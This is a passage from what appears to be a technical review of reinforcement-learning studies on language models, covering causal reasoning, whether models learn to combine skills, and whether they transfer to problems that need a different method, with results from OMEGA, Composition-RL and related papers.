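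The 7B model could already complete enough calculations for RLVR to strengthen the right method. On the most complex intervention questions, the share of its responses that summed over the variables a few at a time rose from 40% to 97.5%, and success rose from 16% to 59%. The shares come from another language model's labels for 80 responses per level, and Lu and colleagues agreed with 37 of the 40 labels they checked.

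Even the 32B model made little progress on counterfactual questions, perhaps partly because few training questions required counterfactual reasoning. The test results above exclude questions where the observation or intervention makes no measurable difference to the answer, which left only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions. If the training set was similar, a model could earn most of the reward without any counterfactual reasoning. On all 8,000 questions, the 7B model's success rate rose from 38% to 66%, far more than on the 712 that required such reasoning. The same training also raised its success rate on intervention questions from 51% to 86%, so it did learn to calculate probabilities better.

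Lu and colleagues described the correct counterfactual method in the prompt, but success hardly changed, so the model faced some obstacle besides not knowing which method to use. In Pang and Wang's experiments, by contrast, the model already used derivation successfully on easier questions, and a different training mixture made it do so on harder ones.

### Combining skills

A longer question may require a model to chain operations it can already do separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this by asking models for the outputs of string functions rather than the inputs. They conclude that models can learn new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Their released data include 500,000 training questions at level 1 (single functions), 500,000 at level 2 (one function applied to the output of another), and a test set at level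 8.

*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect in mathematics. It joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. Training on these pairs improved success on chains of three problems, compared with RL on the original problems:

| Model size | RL on single problems | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

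Better reliability on each part could explain much of this improvement. If the three parts succeed independently, raising the success rate on each from 74% to 89% is enough to raise the overall rate from 40.3% to 69.4%. The improvement carries over to longer chains either way, but it may not involve a separate skill of combining parts.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding. RL on chains of three to five calculations helped only if earlier SFT had included chains of two, even though the model could do each calculation by itself. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues included questions with two functions in RL, while *Select and Improve* started RL at three calculations, where a model that had never seen a chain may have had too few successes to learn from. This would fit the proofs that training needs easy questions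 and small gaps in difficulty.

Training on combined tasks also seems to improve performance on their parts more than training on the parts improves performance on the combined tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports this asymmetry and recommends training on multi-step tasks over training on isolated skills. Lu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between association and intervention questions.

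*OMEGA* reported the least encouraging results. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained a model on two skills separately and tested it on problems that needed both. Success on the separate skills often rose sharply, by nearly 70 points in one case, but success on the combined problems typically rose by about 6 points or less. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill in training with a related one reduced these gains, so practising the relevant skills helped a little.

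But some of the combined problems need more than the two skills. In one example, the training covers common divisors of whole numbers and real roots of polynomials, and the test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that compared the real roots of the two polynomials would find none in common. Failure on such a problem does not show that a model cannot combine what it has learned.

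Combining skills worked better in programming than in *OMEGA*'s mathematics. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained models to write simulations of a bouncing object. The training questions had either a rotating container or a rotating object, while the combined test had both. They report solid gains on such combinations. A program can handle the two rotations in separate pieces of code, which may make these skills easier to combine than the mathematical ones.

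Sun, Cao and colleagues also showed how to train a model that starts with no successes. They used puzzles in an invented programming language, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO made no progress. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later rewarded only fully correct programs. After that switch, success stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose quickly to nearly 100%, including on 100 held-out puzzles. The held-out puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the result shows that a model can learn a method it had seemed to lack, but not that the method extends to harder puzzles.

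### Problems that need a different method

*OMEGA* also includes test problems that look like the training problems but need a different approach. A training problem might be to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a solver can do case by case. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. A much easier method here is to take all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

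RL improved success on the familiar problems, but success on the new ones stayed low and was often zero. The only notable gain was 10 points in one group, where the responses showed that the model still used the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems. On matrix rank problems, success rose by 56 points on the familiar problems but fell from 70% to 40% on the new ones. This is clear negative transfer between problems that look alike, so appearance is not a reliable way to judge whether two questions belong to the same family. Sun, Cao and colleagues also found that programs for bouncing objects still failed when a problem required a new idea, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the motion repeat.
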